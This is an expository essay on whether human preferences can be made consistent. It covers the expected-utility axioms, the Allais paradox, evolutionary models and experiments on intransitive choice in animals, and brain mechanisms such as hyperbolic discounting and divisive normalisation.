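# Can human preferences be made consistent? Evolved agents, the ideal of rational choice, and what engineering could change

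## What consistent preferences are

A person's preferences are inconsistent when no single ranking of the options could fit all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a shopper choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls look equally good to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue one. Each judgement is sensible on its own, but together they form a circle, so she can't use them to choose among all three boxes.

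Economists, psychologists, biologists and philosophers have studied conflicts of this kind. The question is whether people could make their preferences consistent, by thinking harder or by altering their minds and brains, and whether they would have good reason to. The standard definition of consistency comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together.

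### The axioms

A preference is a disposition to rank one option above another, which a person may show in her choices or her considered judgement. Some economists identify preferences with patterns of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Preferences are consistent (some authors write "coherent") when they satisfy certain conditions, which decision theorists call axioms.

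Completeness is the condition that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can rank any two dishes on a menu, ties allowed, has complete preferences over the menu. Few people have complete preferences over everything. Someone who knows she wants the apple out of five pieces of fruit has no need to rank the other four, and she may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Completeness is guaranteed if preferences are just patterns of choice, since a person who must choose will choose something, but it is a strong demand if they are judgements, and many philosophers deny that rationality imposes it. A common weaker requirement is that a person should at least be able to fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms.

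Someone with transitive preferences who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The ornament shopper's preferences are not transitive. Neither are those of a coffee drinker facing a row of 1,000 cups, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. She cannot taste the difference between adjacent cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

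Two further axioms concern gambles, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Continuity requires that if one outcome ranks between a worse and a better one, some gamble between the worse and the better is exactly as good as the middle one. People often reject this when the worse outcome is death and the better one is a gain of $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped, which is a gamble with a very small chance of death.

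Independence is the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. Suppose a woman would rather spend her week off at the sea than in the mountains. Her employer then says a coin toss will decide whether she gets the week off. Under independence, she should still book the sea. If she loses the toss, she will be at work whichever trip she booked, so that possibility gives her no reason to switch.

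The independence of irrelevant alternatives has a similar name but concerns the set of options available. It requires that adding or removing a third option not change the ranking of the first two. Anyone who always takes the top item from one fixed ranking satisfies it. A polite dinner guest may violate it by taking nothing when offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, but taking the apple when an orange is also offered.

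### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence amount to when a person satisfies all four. Her preferences over gambles then behave as if she had attached a number, a utility, to each outcome and always preferred the gamble with the higher average. For a gamble L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that average, the expected utility, is

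EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

and she prefers L to another gamble M exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M). The converse holds as well: anyone whose preferences fit such a formula satisfies the four axioms.

Utilities are numbers derived from a person's preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff is assigned a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Utilities in this sense do not measure pleasure, and they are not enough on their own to compare one traveller's gain with another's.

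The theorem shows that preferences satisfying the axioms have this representation, not that anyone ought to satisfy them. The French economist Maurice Allais made this point in the early 1950s against the American defenders of expected utility, and *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) reconstructs his argument. Both sides agreed that real people do not maximise expected utility, but they disagreed about whether a rational person would. Allais argued that deriving the formula from axioms could not settle this, because one can also ask why a rational person should obey the axioms. Defenders need a further argument, and the best known is that a person with cyclic preferences would accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off for certain.

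### The Allais choices

Allais also had a counter-example. During a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, he put one or more choice problems to the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of expected utility, and Savage's answers violated the theory. Allais's published version has prizes of 100 and 500 million francs. With 1 and 5 million dollars instead, and 100 numbered tickets of which the organiser draws one, it looks like this:

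| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

In the first choice, A gives 1 million for certain, while B gives an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, C gives an 11% chance of 1 million and D gives a 10% chance of 5 million. Many people understandably take A and then D. If they took B, they might get nothing when they could have had 1 million for certain. With C or D they will probably get nothing anyway, so they may as well try for the larger prize.

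No utility function fits this pair of answers. Whoever prefers A to B must have

u(1m) > 0.89·u(1m) + 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0),

and taking 0.89·u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0).

Whoever prefers D to C must have

0.10·u(5m) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m) + 0.89·u(0),

and taking away 0.89·u(0) leaves

0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m).

That is the previous result with the sign reversed. However much or little a person values money, she cannot satisfy both.

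In the table's last column, which covers tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. In the other columns, A is identical to C, and B to D. By independence, the shared column should make no difference, so anyone who takes A over B should take C over D. Mongin notes that the argument also assumes that people treat a gamble whose prize is another gamble just like a single gamble with the same overall odds. A person who rejects that assumption could choose A and D without violating independence, but she would still have no utility function.

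In the early experiments that Mongin reviews, between 27% and 61% of subjects violated expected utility on problems of this type. These violations can be small. For one version of the problem, *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that shifting the mixing probabilities by only 0.02 reconciles the common answers with an approximate form of independence. This result applies to the four gambles in the example, not to a person's behaviour in general.

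### Error, change of mind and feeling torn

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same pair of options twice within minutes. Some apparent violations of consistency are therefore slips, and slips can form a misleading pattern. In a relative of the Allais problem, a person chooses first between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the sure $3,000 should also prefer the $3,000 gamble, but the difference in expected utility between her options is a quarter as large in the second pair, so random noise of the same size will reverse her choice more often. Suppose she picks the $3,000 option 90% of the time in the first pair. With a standard (logistic) model of noise, she picks it about 63% of the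 time in the second. She will then give the Allais-like answers, the sure $3,000 followed by the $4,000 gamble, in about a third of trials and the opposite inconsistent pair in about 6%, even though her underlying preferences are consistent.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, show that the bias depends on how the noise enters. It disappears if the noise is in the person's taste for the prizes rather than in her evaluation of each gamble. They recommend a stricter test that works in both cases. It counts someone as preferring an option only if she chooses it more than half the time, and checks whether that majority reverses. Of 143 published studies, 41% show the pattern under this test and 7% show the reverse pattern, although the pattern is much rarer when experimenters use prizes and probabilities outside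 the usual range. So noise explains only part of the evidence.

The axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, so a change of mind doesn't violate them. Someone can consistently prefer soup to cake at noon and, having eaten lunch, cake to soup at four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* points out that experiments on intransitive choice have often treated choices people made at different times as if they expressed one state of mind. This weakens some of the classic evidence for preference cycles.

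A person can also feel torn without being inconsistent. A man agonising over two job offers may have a settled ranking that a few days' thought would bring out. He may have no ranking yet and be free to form either one. Or the jobs may differ in ways that he cannot put on one scale, however long he thinks. In the last two cases his preferences are incomplete, which breaks an axiom, but they do not contradict each other. The ornament shopper's preferences do, because she has made all her comparisons and cannot fit them into one ranking.

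### Redescribing the options

The polite guest has a good reply to anyone who calls her inconsistent. She was choosing between taking the last apple and taking nothing, and taking the last apple is a different act from taking one fruit of several. If the options are described this way, one ranking covers all her choices. The philosopher John Broome has defended transitivity along these lines. A full description of an option should mention the other options available if they change how the chooser sees it, and if they don't, her ranking should not shift.

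The Allais answers yield to the same treatment. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be a worse outcome than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. Write the regret into the outcome, and the top left cell of gamble B no longer matches that of gamble D, so independence no longer links the two choices. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, work this out for the $3,000 and $4,000 gambles. They let utility depend on the money received and also on what the other option would have paid:

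utility = money received + f(r), with f(r) = 1 − e^(−λr),

where r is the amount by which the chosen option beat the other one, negative if it did worse, and λ sets the strength of regret. Preferences of this form satisfy all four axioms so long as an outcome includes both payments. Describe the outcomes by the money received alone, and the same preferences can violate independence and even transitivity.

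Anyone who uses this kind of redescription is making a claim about the person. Koch and colleagues give λ = 0.003 as a value that produces the common answers. At that value, ending up with nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 hurts as much as losing about $8,100, while finishing $3,000 ahead of the other option adds the equivalent of one dollar. Some people may be like that, and one can check by asking them or by watching what they do in other situations.

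Without limits on how options may be redescribed, any choices can be made to look consistent. The ornament shopper's choices become consistent if "box 1 when the alternative is box 2" and "box 1 when the alternative is box 3" count as different items, but the same method would work for anyone else. In notes on how to resolve inconsistent preferences, niplav (2023) points out that if the options are entire histories of the universe, every possible behaviour maximises some expected utility, because no history ever comes up twice. The axioms then rule out nothing. Some theorists accept this and treat expected utility as a way of describing what people want, not as a standard they could fail to meet. Others count a difference between options only if a person could reasonably care about it, or if it helps to give a simple account of her preferences as a whole. Anyone who wants to ask whether people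 are inconsistent needs some restriction of this kind, and has to fix the description of the options before looking at the choices.

### Attainable, possible, desirable

The question of whether human preferences can be made consistent combines three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Whether an actual person could come to satisfy the axioms, with training, drugs or a redesigned brain, is a question of psychology. In the strictest sense she could not, because the theory assumes that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. Savage noticed that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully. How close a person could come, and over which choices, remains an open question.

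Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a person indifferent between all outcomes satisfies all four axioms. It is harder for someone to be consistent and also keep the values she most cares about, and doing both may be logically impossible. If no single ranking can satisfy those values, a better brain will not help her, and she must give up a value or an axiom.

Whether consistency is desirable is a separate question, and it is the one the two sides in Paris disagreed about. Savage described his axioms there as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". Allais thought that a prudent person who knew the odds might violate them and still be perfectly rational.

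## How natural selection produces inconsistent choices

A person's dispositions to choose are partly a product of natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it satisfies the axioms of rational choice. Biologists describe behaviour in terms of decision rules, which are dispositions to make certain choices in certain circumstances. A rule spreads if the animals that follow it reproduce more, on average, than animals that follow a different one. The average covers the circumstances that their ancestors actually met, and common circumstances count for more than rare ones. If a rule produces absurd choices in circumstances that no ancestor faced, selection does nothing to correct it.

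A mutation that makes an animal's choices more consistent spreads only if it increases the animal's offspring on balance. Suppose a mutation prevents a contradictory pair of choices that would reduce an animal's offspring by a tenth, but only one animal in fifty ever faces those choices. The mutation saves 0.2% of offspring on average. If it also requires extra brain tissue that reduces offspring by 1%, it will disappear.

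*Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) discusses two explanations for animals' seemingly bad decisions. A rule that worked well where it evolved may work badly somewhere new, such as a laboratory. Or the decision may have been good, and biologists misjudged it because their model of the animal's problem was too simple. Evolution also gave animals, including humans, many separate drives instead of the single aim of leaving descendants, and these drives can conflict.

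### When the best rule breaks an axiom

Suppose an animal does best by getting as much energy per second as it can, and it spends 6 seconds searching before each meal. Every search turns up two foods, and the animal can eat only one. Food A gives 10 units of energy and takes 10 seconds to eat, while food B gives 6 units and takes 4 seconds.

Always A: 10 / (6 + 10) = 0.625 units per second

Always B: 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6 units per second

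So it should eat A. Now suppose that half of all searches also turn up food C, which gives 20 units in 4 seconds. The animal should obviously take C when it can. To see what it should do the rest of the time, count one search with C and one without:

C, otherwise A: (20 + 10) / (6 + 4 + 6 + 10) = 1.15 units per second

C, otherwise B: (20 + 6) / (6 + 4 + 6 + 4) = 1.3 units per second

Now it should eat B. Food A has 4 more units than B but takes 6 seconds longer to eat. Without C around, the animal could earn fewer than 4 units in those 6 seconds, so A is worth the time. With C around, it could earn almost 8. It would even do better to walk past A and keep searching, which gives 1.25 units per second, than to eat it.

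This reversal does not quite break an axiom, because the independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns the options on offer at one moment, and C is not on offer when the animal picks B. However, *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate both this axiom and transitivity. This happens because the available foods may soon disappear, or better ones may soon reappear, so the current options help predict what the animal will be able to eat later.

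Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, give a simple version with different numbers. Food A has 20 units and takes 20 minutes to eat, B has 8 units and takes 5 minutes, and C has 18 units and takes 10 minutes. A and C vanish almost at once if the animal doesn't start on them, and they don't come back. B, if it is there at the start, stays, and the animal can return to it as often as it likes. Over 20 minutes, its best choices are these:

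| On offer | Best plan | Energy | Next best plan | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B four times | 32 | A | 20 |
| B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times | 32 |
| A and C | A | 20 | C, then nothing | 18 |
| A, B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times | 32 |

The animal chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is a preference cycle. Adding B to the choice between A and C also makes it switch from A to C. Any animal that chose consistently among these options would get less food.

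The University of Bristol, where the three biologists worked, compared the animal to a property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. She might prefer house B to house A if those were the only two on the market. But the houses take different lengths of time to renovate, so if a third house were also for sale, it could be best to start with A.

Capuchin monkeys may respond to lost time in a similar way. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) offered twelve capuchins a choice between a favourite food alone and the same food plus a piece of one they liked much less. As a group, the monkeys preferred the larger offer. But eight of the twelve showed no preference when the next trial came 10 seconds later, and five showed none when it came 30 seconds later. One explanation is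 that eating the less-liked food delays the next chance at the favourite, although other studies have not always found that the interval matters.

Hunger and danger can produce cycles too. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, describes an earlier model in which an animal must get through the winter without starving. It can look for food in three ways, which differ in how likely it is to find food and to meet a predator. A well-fed animal should choose the safest way and a starving one the most productive. When its reserves are between these extremes, the best strategy includes intransitive choices. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain why in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. While a dangerous but rich feeding place is available, the animal can play safe, because it can go there if its reserves run low. Without that place, it may have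 to take moderate risks now to avoid starving later. So an option can affect the choice between two others even if the animal never uses it.

Gambles raise a similar problem, and Huneman and Martens report an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha. Suppose a food source gives 9 units or 1 unit of energy with equal probability, and each unit becomes one offspring. If the risk comes from the weather, all the animals that gamble win or lose together. Over one good season and one bad one, their line multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9. If each animal has its own luck, as it might with predators, about half of them win each season. They have an average of 5 offspring each, so over two seasons the line multiplies by 5 × 5 = 25. A food source that always gives 4 units multiplies the line by 4 × 4 = 16. Selection therefore favours the gamble over the sure 4 units when luck is separate, and the sure 4 units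 when luck is shared. Each animal's own odds are the same in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on the energy an animal gets can produce both choices.

### Good rules in the wrong place

A rule can also evolve because it helps in the wild and then fail when an experimenter changes the conditions. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave captive starlings a choice between two sources of food. One gave food half the time, and the bird found out after ten seconds. The other gave food only a fifth of the time, but a signal showed at once whether food was coming. The bird had to wait ten seconds either way, so the information was useless to it. By the end of training, the starlings picked the informative source 99.9% of the time. They kept picking it when the experimenters cut its chance of food to one in ten, and so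 lost four-fifths of the food they could have had.

The information would have been useful on a hunt, because a predator that sees its prey escape can give up the chase. If a full chase takes ten seconds and the predator wastes no time on hopeless ones, it spends ten seconds chasing for each catch, however rare catches are. If it catches half its prey but can't tell when a chase is hopeless, it spends twenty seconds per catch. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the signal until just before the outcome, when it would no longer save a hunter any time. The strong preference for the informative source disappeared.

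A starling that always picks the informative source gets less food than it could, but its choices are consistent. Misfiring rules can also produce inconsistent choices. Fawcett and colleagues review experiments in which birds, insects and fish preferred whichever food they had first learned about when hungry, even if the alternative was just as good or better. Such an animal values a food according to its history, so its ranking of two foods can reverse if it meets them in a different order. In simulations, this way of learning evolves when conditions change slowly between rich and poor, the best food differs between them, and the animals can't tell directly which conditions they are in. Hunger is then a sign of hard times, when choosing the right food matters most.

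Explanations like these are easy to invent. As Huneman and Martens point out, someone could explain any bad choice as a by-product of making good choices in more common circumstances, and without numbers or experiments no one could show otherwise. The starling explanation at least led to a prediction that could have failed. Fawcett and colleagues suggest comparing species as another test. If biases of this kind evolved in response to changing conditions, some should be stronger in animals that live on short-lived, patchy foods such as fruit and nectar than in animals that graze.

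### Many drives in place of one goal

Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, yet it did not produce animals that want only to spread their genes. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. An animal with that single goal would eat because it knew that food helped it to reproduce. It would stop eating sweets as soon as they became bad for it, and it would have no use for contraception.

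An animal that tried to maximise its genetic fitness would also need to know a great deal about what affects it, or it would do badly. Biologists worked out the modern concept of genetic fitness only in the twentieth century. Long before any animal could plan far ahead, brains learned from rewards that came soon after an action and that tended to go with reproduction in the long run. For example, an animal eats fat in autumn because it finds fat delicious, without foreseeing that the fat will keep it alive until it mates in spring. When brains that could plan evolved, they planned how to get the rewards they already had, which was a much smaller change than replacing all of those rewards with one goal. So people want food, sex, status, friends, knowledge and the welfare of their children for their own sakes, even when these things do nothing for reproduction.

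Yudkowsky explains why people have many drives, but having many drives does not make anyone inconsistent. If each drive adds a fixed number of points to an option and an animal takes the option with the highest total, its choices will be transitive however many drives it has. The ornament shopper would not have chosen in a circle if she had added up scores for all three balls in each box. Having several drives leads to contradictions when the weight of one drive depends on which other options are available.

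Natural selection can set the balance between two drives only for trade-offs that come up often. Human ancestors regularly had to weigh food against danger, so a fairly stable balance between the two may have evolved. They never had to choose between saving for a pension and paying for a holiday, so selection could not have set a balance for that choice.

### A cycle in a worm

In *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, one attraction can change the strength of another. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish, with a different odour or salt on either side, and counted where they went. They made 378 pairwise comparisons among 28 options. In more than 85% of these, the worms mostly went to the option that attracted more worms when it was alone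 in the dish.

But three odours produced a reliable cycle. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce such a cycle even if each member has a consistent ranking, because the rankings may differ. To check whether this explained the result, the experimenters retested the few worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole in a first trial. Most of them chose diacetyl the second time, so they had no fixed ranking with trimethylthiazole at the top.

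The team traced the cycle to the worms' sensory neurons, mainly a pair called AWA. These neurons respond to both diacetyl and trimethylthiazole, apparently through different receptors. When diacetyl was in the air, the worms avoided trimethylthiazole instead of approaching it. Trimethylthiazole in the air had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. Mutant worms without the diacetyl receptor approached trimethylthiazole whether or not diacetyl was present. In normal worms, the attraction of trimethylthiazole depends on what else they can smell, so no fixed score could describe it.

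The same interference made the worms' choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. About twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl when the third option was a neutral liquid, but the ratio reversed when the third option was trimethylthiazole, although only about a tenth of the worms went to the trimethylthiazole.

Cycles were still unusual. The data allowed a firm classification of 243 sets of three different substances, and only 3% were fully intransitive. If the worms had chosen at random, a quarter of the sets would have been cycles, since two of the eight possible patterns of results among three options are cycles. The 3% figure depends heavily on which substances and doses the experimenters include.

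### Where animals are consistent

The same species does well on a stricter test when choosing between foods. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) offered single worms two kinds of bacteria in varying proportions, one more nutritious than the other, and recorded how much of each they ate. Economists use a similar test on human shoppers. If someone buys basket A when she could have afforded more than basket B, she should not buy basket B when she could have afforded more than basket A. The worms' choices met the conditions for maximising a utility function, and a function that economists often use for human consumers fitted those choices well. However, because the experiment used only two foods, it could not have found a cycle among three options, which Iwanir and colleagues found with odours.

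Other animals can pass tests of transitivity. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017) let mice choose between dispensers that differed either in how much water they gave or in how often they gave it. The mice's choices were transitive, and adding a worse dispenser did not change their preferences among the others. Researchers have found violations of transitivity in cats, birds, insects and single-celled organisms, but Rivalan and colleagues know of only one case in which the options differed in a single respect. Violations usually occur when an animal has to trade one thing off against another, such as the size of a reward against the wait for it.

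Animals can still choose consistently between complicated options when the choice matters enough. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male fruit flies ranked females from different genetic lines transitively and had more offspring by choosing this way.

Consistency also varies within one animal. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, gave six marmosets repeated choices between five foods. When they were well fed, about 16% of the possible sets of three choices formed a cycle. When they were hungry, about 5% did, close to the 4% in an earlier study of people. The monkeys' favourite foods stayed much the same, so they seem to have kept the same rankings and followed them more closely when hungry. A mistake does more harm to a hungry monkey, and a full one may also have been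 sampling foods to see whether they were still good.

### Inconsistent preferences or a poor description?

Some animals that appear to break an axiom may be choosing consistently between options that the experimenter has described badly. Starlings are the clearest example. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, trained starlings to choose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter one. They also trained the birds with a third option, one of two decoys that were worse value than either meal. The birds' preference for the larger meal seemed to depend on which decoy they had trained with. Human shoppers show similar effects, which psychologists usually explain by how people compare options.

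But one decoy gave the starlings more food over the day than the other, so the birds had different amounts of energy when they chose. When the experimenters left out the decoys and gave the birds different amounts of extra food, the preference shifted in the same way. When they kept the decoys and used extra food to even out what the birds ate, the shift disappeared. The groups with decoys had only six birds each, and the decoy effect itself fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the results suggest that the decoys worked by changing how hungry the birds were. If so, the birds broke no axiom, because preferences can change with hunger without being inconsistent.

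The foraging cycle in Huneman and Martens's example disappears in the same way if the options are plans instead of foods. "C, then B twice" is worth 34 units, "B four times" 32, "A" 20 and "C, then nothing" 18, and this one ranking covers every row of the table. Food C seemed to change rank only because it began a good plan when B was available and a poor one when B was not. Fawcett and colleagues point out that the axioms apply to one-off choices, which can include a choice between whole decision rules, while animals make long sequences of choices. According to Veit, Okasha concludes that one should judge the strategy and not each choice it leads to.

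This kind of redescription depends on facts about the environment, which experimenters can change. If an animal's choices form a cycle because some foods last longer than others, the cycle should vanish once the animal learns that all the foods last equally long. If the cycle persists, the animal is following a rule that no longer suits its situation. That may be common in laboratories, where the options in one trial usually don't predict the options in the next but the animal may behave as if they did.

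The worms' odour cycle is harder to reconcile with consistent preferences. Counting trimethylthiazole as a different option when diacetyl is nearby would make sense of the worms' behaviour only if trimethylthiazole were then a worse sign of food, which Iwanir and colleagues do not show. They explain the cycle by how two signals interact in one pair of neurons, and they used concentrations that may not be typical of the worms' natural surroundings. The cycle is most likely a side effect of how the neurons work, and it is the best example here of really inconsistent preferences.

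### What this implies for humans

Selection gives no general reason to expect people's preferences to be consistent, and several reasons to expect that some are not. But the reasons may differ from those for starlings or worms. Iwanir and colleagues note that mammalian brains are organised completely differently from the worm's nervous system, so human inconsistencies may arise from interactions between brain regions rather than in single sensory neurons. The hunger explanation does not easily carry over to people either. A starling has to learn what its options are by eating, which changes how hungry it is, whereas an experimenter can tell people the options, and a decoy on a questionnaire can sway them without their eating anything.

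Fitness also differs from what a person wants. Biologists may be able to show that a human decision rule was the best way for people's ancestors to leave descendants, and that it was perfectly consistent by that standard. This would not make anyone's preferences consistent now, because hardly anyone is trying to have as many descendants as possible. If a woman prefers one flat to another but reverses her preference when an estate agent shows her a third, it does not help her that the same habit once helped her ancestors find food. But she may learn something from the third flat about what else is likely to come on the market. In that case the reversal serves her own aims, and she has no reason to correct it.

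Natural selection's failure to make people consistent doesn't show that they can't become so. Selection favoured consistency only where the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and both have changed. People today face choices that their ancestors never did, and they can write their preferences down and compare them. But some apparently inconsistent rules may still be useful, so anyone who wants to remove one should first find out what it is for. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg apply this idea to proposed enhancements by asking why evolution has not already made the change.

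## How the brain makes one person's choices conflict

A human brain is much harder to trace than a worm's, but psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed three mechanisms that could make one person's choices conflict. She may discount delayed rewards in a way that changes how she ranks them as time passes. Her neurons may code the value of each option relative to the others on offer. Or separate systems in her brain may favour different options.

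### Rewards that gain value as they get closer

Over breakfast, it is easy to rule out television and plan an evening of serious reading. By evening, the television wins. Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, uses this case to introduce discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. A common formula for the present value V of a delayed reward is

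V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. The curve is a hyperbola, hence the name hyperbolic discounting.

Take a woman with k = 0.2 per day who can have either $60 on a certain day or $100 five days later:

| When she chooses | Value of the $60 | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days before the $60 is due | 60 / 5 = 12 | 100 / 6 = 16.7 |
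| 2.5 days before | 60 / 1.5 = 40 | 100 / 2.5 = 40 |
| On the day | 60 / 1 = 60 | 100 / 2 = 50 |

She plans to wait the extra five days for the $100, but when the $60 becomes available, she takes it. Adding five days to a twenty-day wait reduces a reward's value to her by a sixth, but the same delay reduces it by half when she could have the money immediately.

Financial professionals discount at a constant rate, using V = A·e^(−kD), which never produces a reversal. At a rate of 0.12 per day, the $60 is worth 60 on the day it is available, when the $100 is worth 54.9. Twenty days earlier, they are worth 5.4 and 5.0. Both values have shrunk by the same factor, so the $60 is still worth more.

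At any one moment, the hyperbolic discounter gives each reward a single number and ranks the rewards by it, so she breaks none of the axioms. The conflict is between her rankings at different times. Twenty days ahead, she would gladly bind herself to wait, but on the day she would pay to get out of that commitment. Both rankings concern the same sums of money on the same dates, so this differs from preferring soup at noon and cake at four.

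### Bargaining selves or errors of control

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose theory Foxall draws on, treats such a person as a series of selves with different interests. The self who makes the plan wants the $100, and the self who could have the $60 at once wants the $60. The earlier self cannot simply command the later one, but the later self knows what the earlier selves did. If she takes the $60 today, she has reason to expect that she will take it next time too, so giving in may lose her a series of larger rewards.

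Ainslie calls adding up such a series "bundling." Suppose the woman faces the same choice every ten days. In the first round, the $60 is worth 60 to her now and the delayed $100 is worth only 50. Over four rounds, the smaller rewards are worth 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 = 100.6, and the larger ones are worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 104.2. If she believes that today's choice will settle the next three, she waits for the larger reward. Over only three rounds, the smaller rewards would still be worth slightly more. Bundling would make no difference to someone who discounts at a constant rate, because that person would prefer the same reward in every round.

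On a rival view, there is only one self, who sometimes fails to do what she prefers. Foxall describes a model of addiction along these lines, in which an impulsive system is overactive and the executive system that normally restrains it, in the prefrontal cortex, is underactive. There is some evidence that restraint matters, as Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, cite experiments in which interfering with slow, effortful thinking made people more likely to choose smaller immediate rewards. But this result also fits Ainslie's theory, because thinking about a whole series of choices takes effort.

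If the woman judges the $60 to be the better choice as she takes it, her preference has changed. If she still judges the $100 to be better, her considered preferences may have been consistent all along, and she needs better control over her actions, not different preferences.

### Value relative to the other options

A neuron can fire only so fast, yet the options a person compares may be worth anything from a biscuit to a house. One solution is to code each option's value as a share of the total on offer, which neuroscientists call divisive normalisation. Sensory systems do something similar when they adjust to contrast. In a simple version, the response R to an option with value V is

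R = V / (s + sum of all V)

where s is a constant. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found relative coding of this kind in monkeys. Neurons in the parietal cortex responded to the value of looking at one target relative to the values of the alternatives.

Let s = 2, and let options A, B and C have values of 10, 8 and 5. Suppose also that each response varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.1:

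| | A and B on offer | A, B and C on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Response to A | 10 / 20 = 0.50 | 10 / 25 = 0.40 |
| Response to B | 8 / 20 = 0.40 | 8 / 25 = 0.32 |
| Gap between them | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Chance that noise puts B ahead of A | 24% | 29% |

The third option, C, does not change the order of A and B, so without noise it would have no effect on the choice between them. With noise, the smaller gap between A and B leads to more mistakes. The person still chooses A most of the time, so she would pass the majority test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend.

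In *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013) reported that both monkeys and people chose the better of two options less often as the value of a third option increased.

Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020) repeated the human experiment in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives* and did not find the effect. Their 102 participants first bid for snacks, to show how much they valued each one, and then chose among three at a time. In one comparison, they picked the better of the top two snacks 70.3% of the time when the third was valuable and 70.4% when it was not. A second experiment, which tracked 37 people's eye movements, also found no effect. In simulations of the first experiment, the main tests detected normalisation about 85% of the time when it was present.

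Gluth and colleagues also found a likely flaw in the original analysis, which divided the value of the third snack by the average value of the other two. If the third snack is worth 1 and this ratio is as high as 0.8, the other two are worth 2.5 in total. Since each is worth more than 1, they differ by less than 0.5, which makes it hard to choose between them regardless of any effect of the third snack. When Gluth and colleagues simulated people without normalisation, a comparison based on this ratio still showed an effect in 27% of cases.

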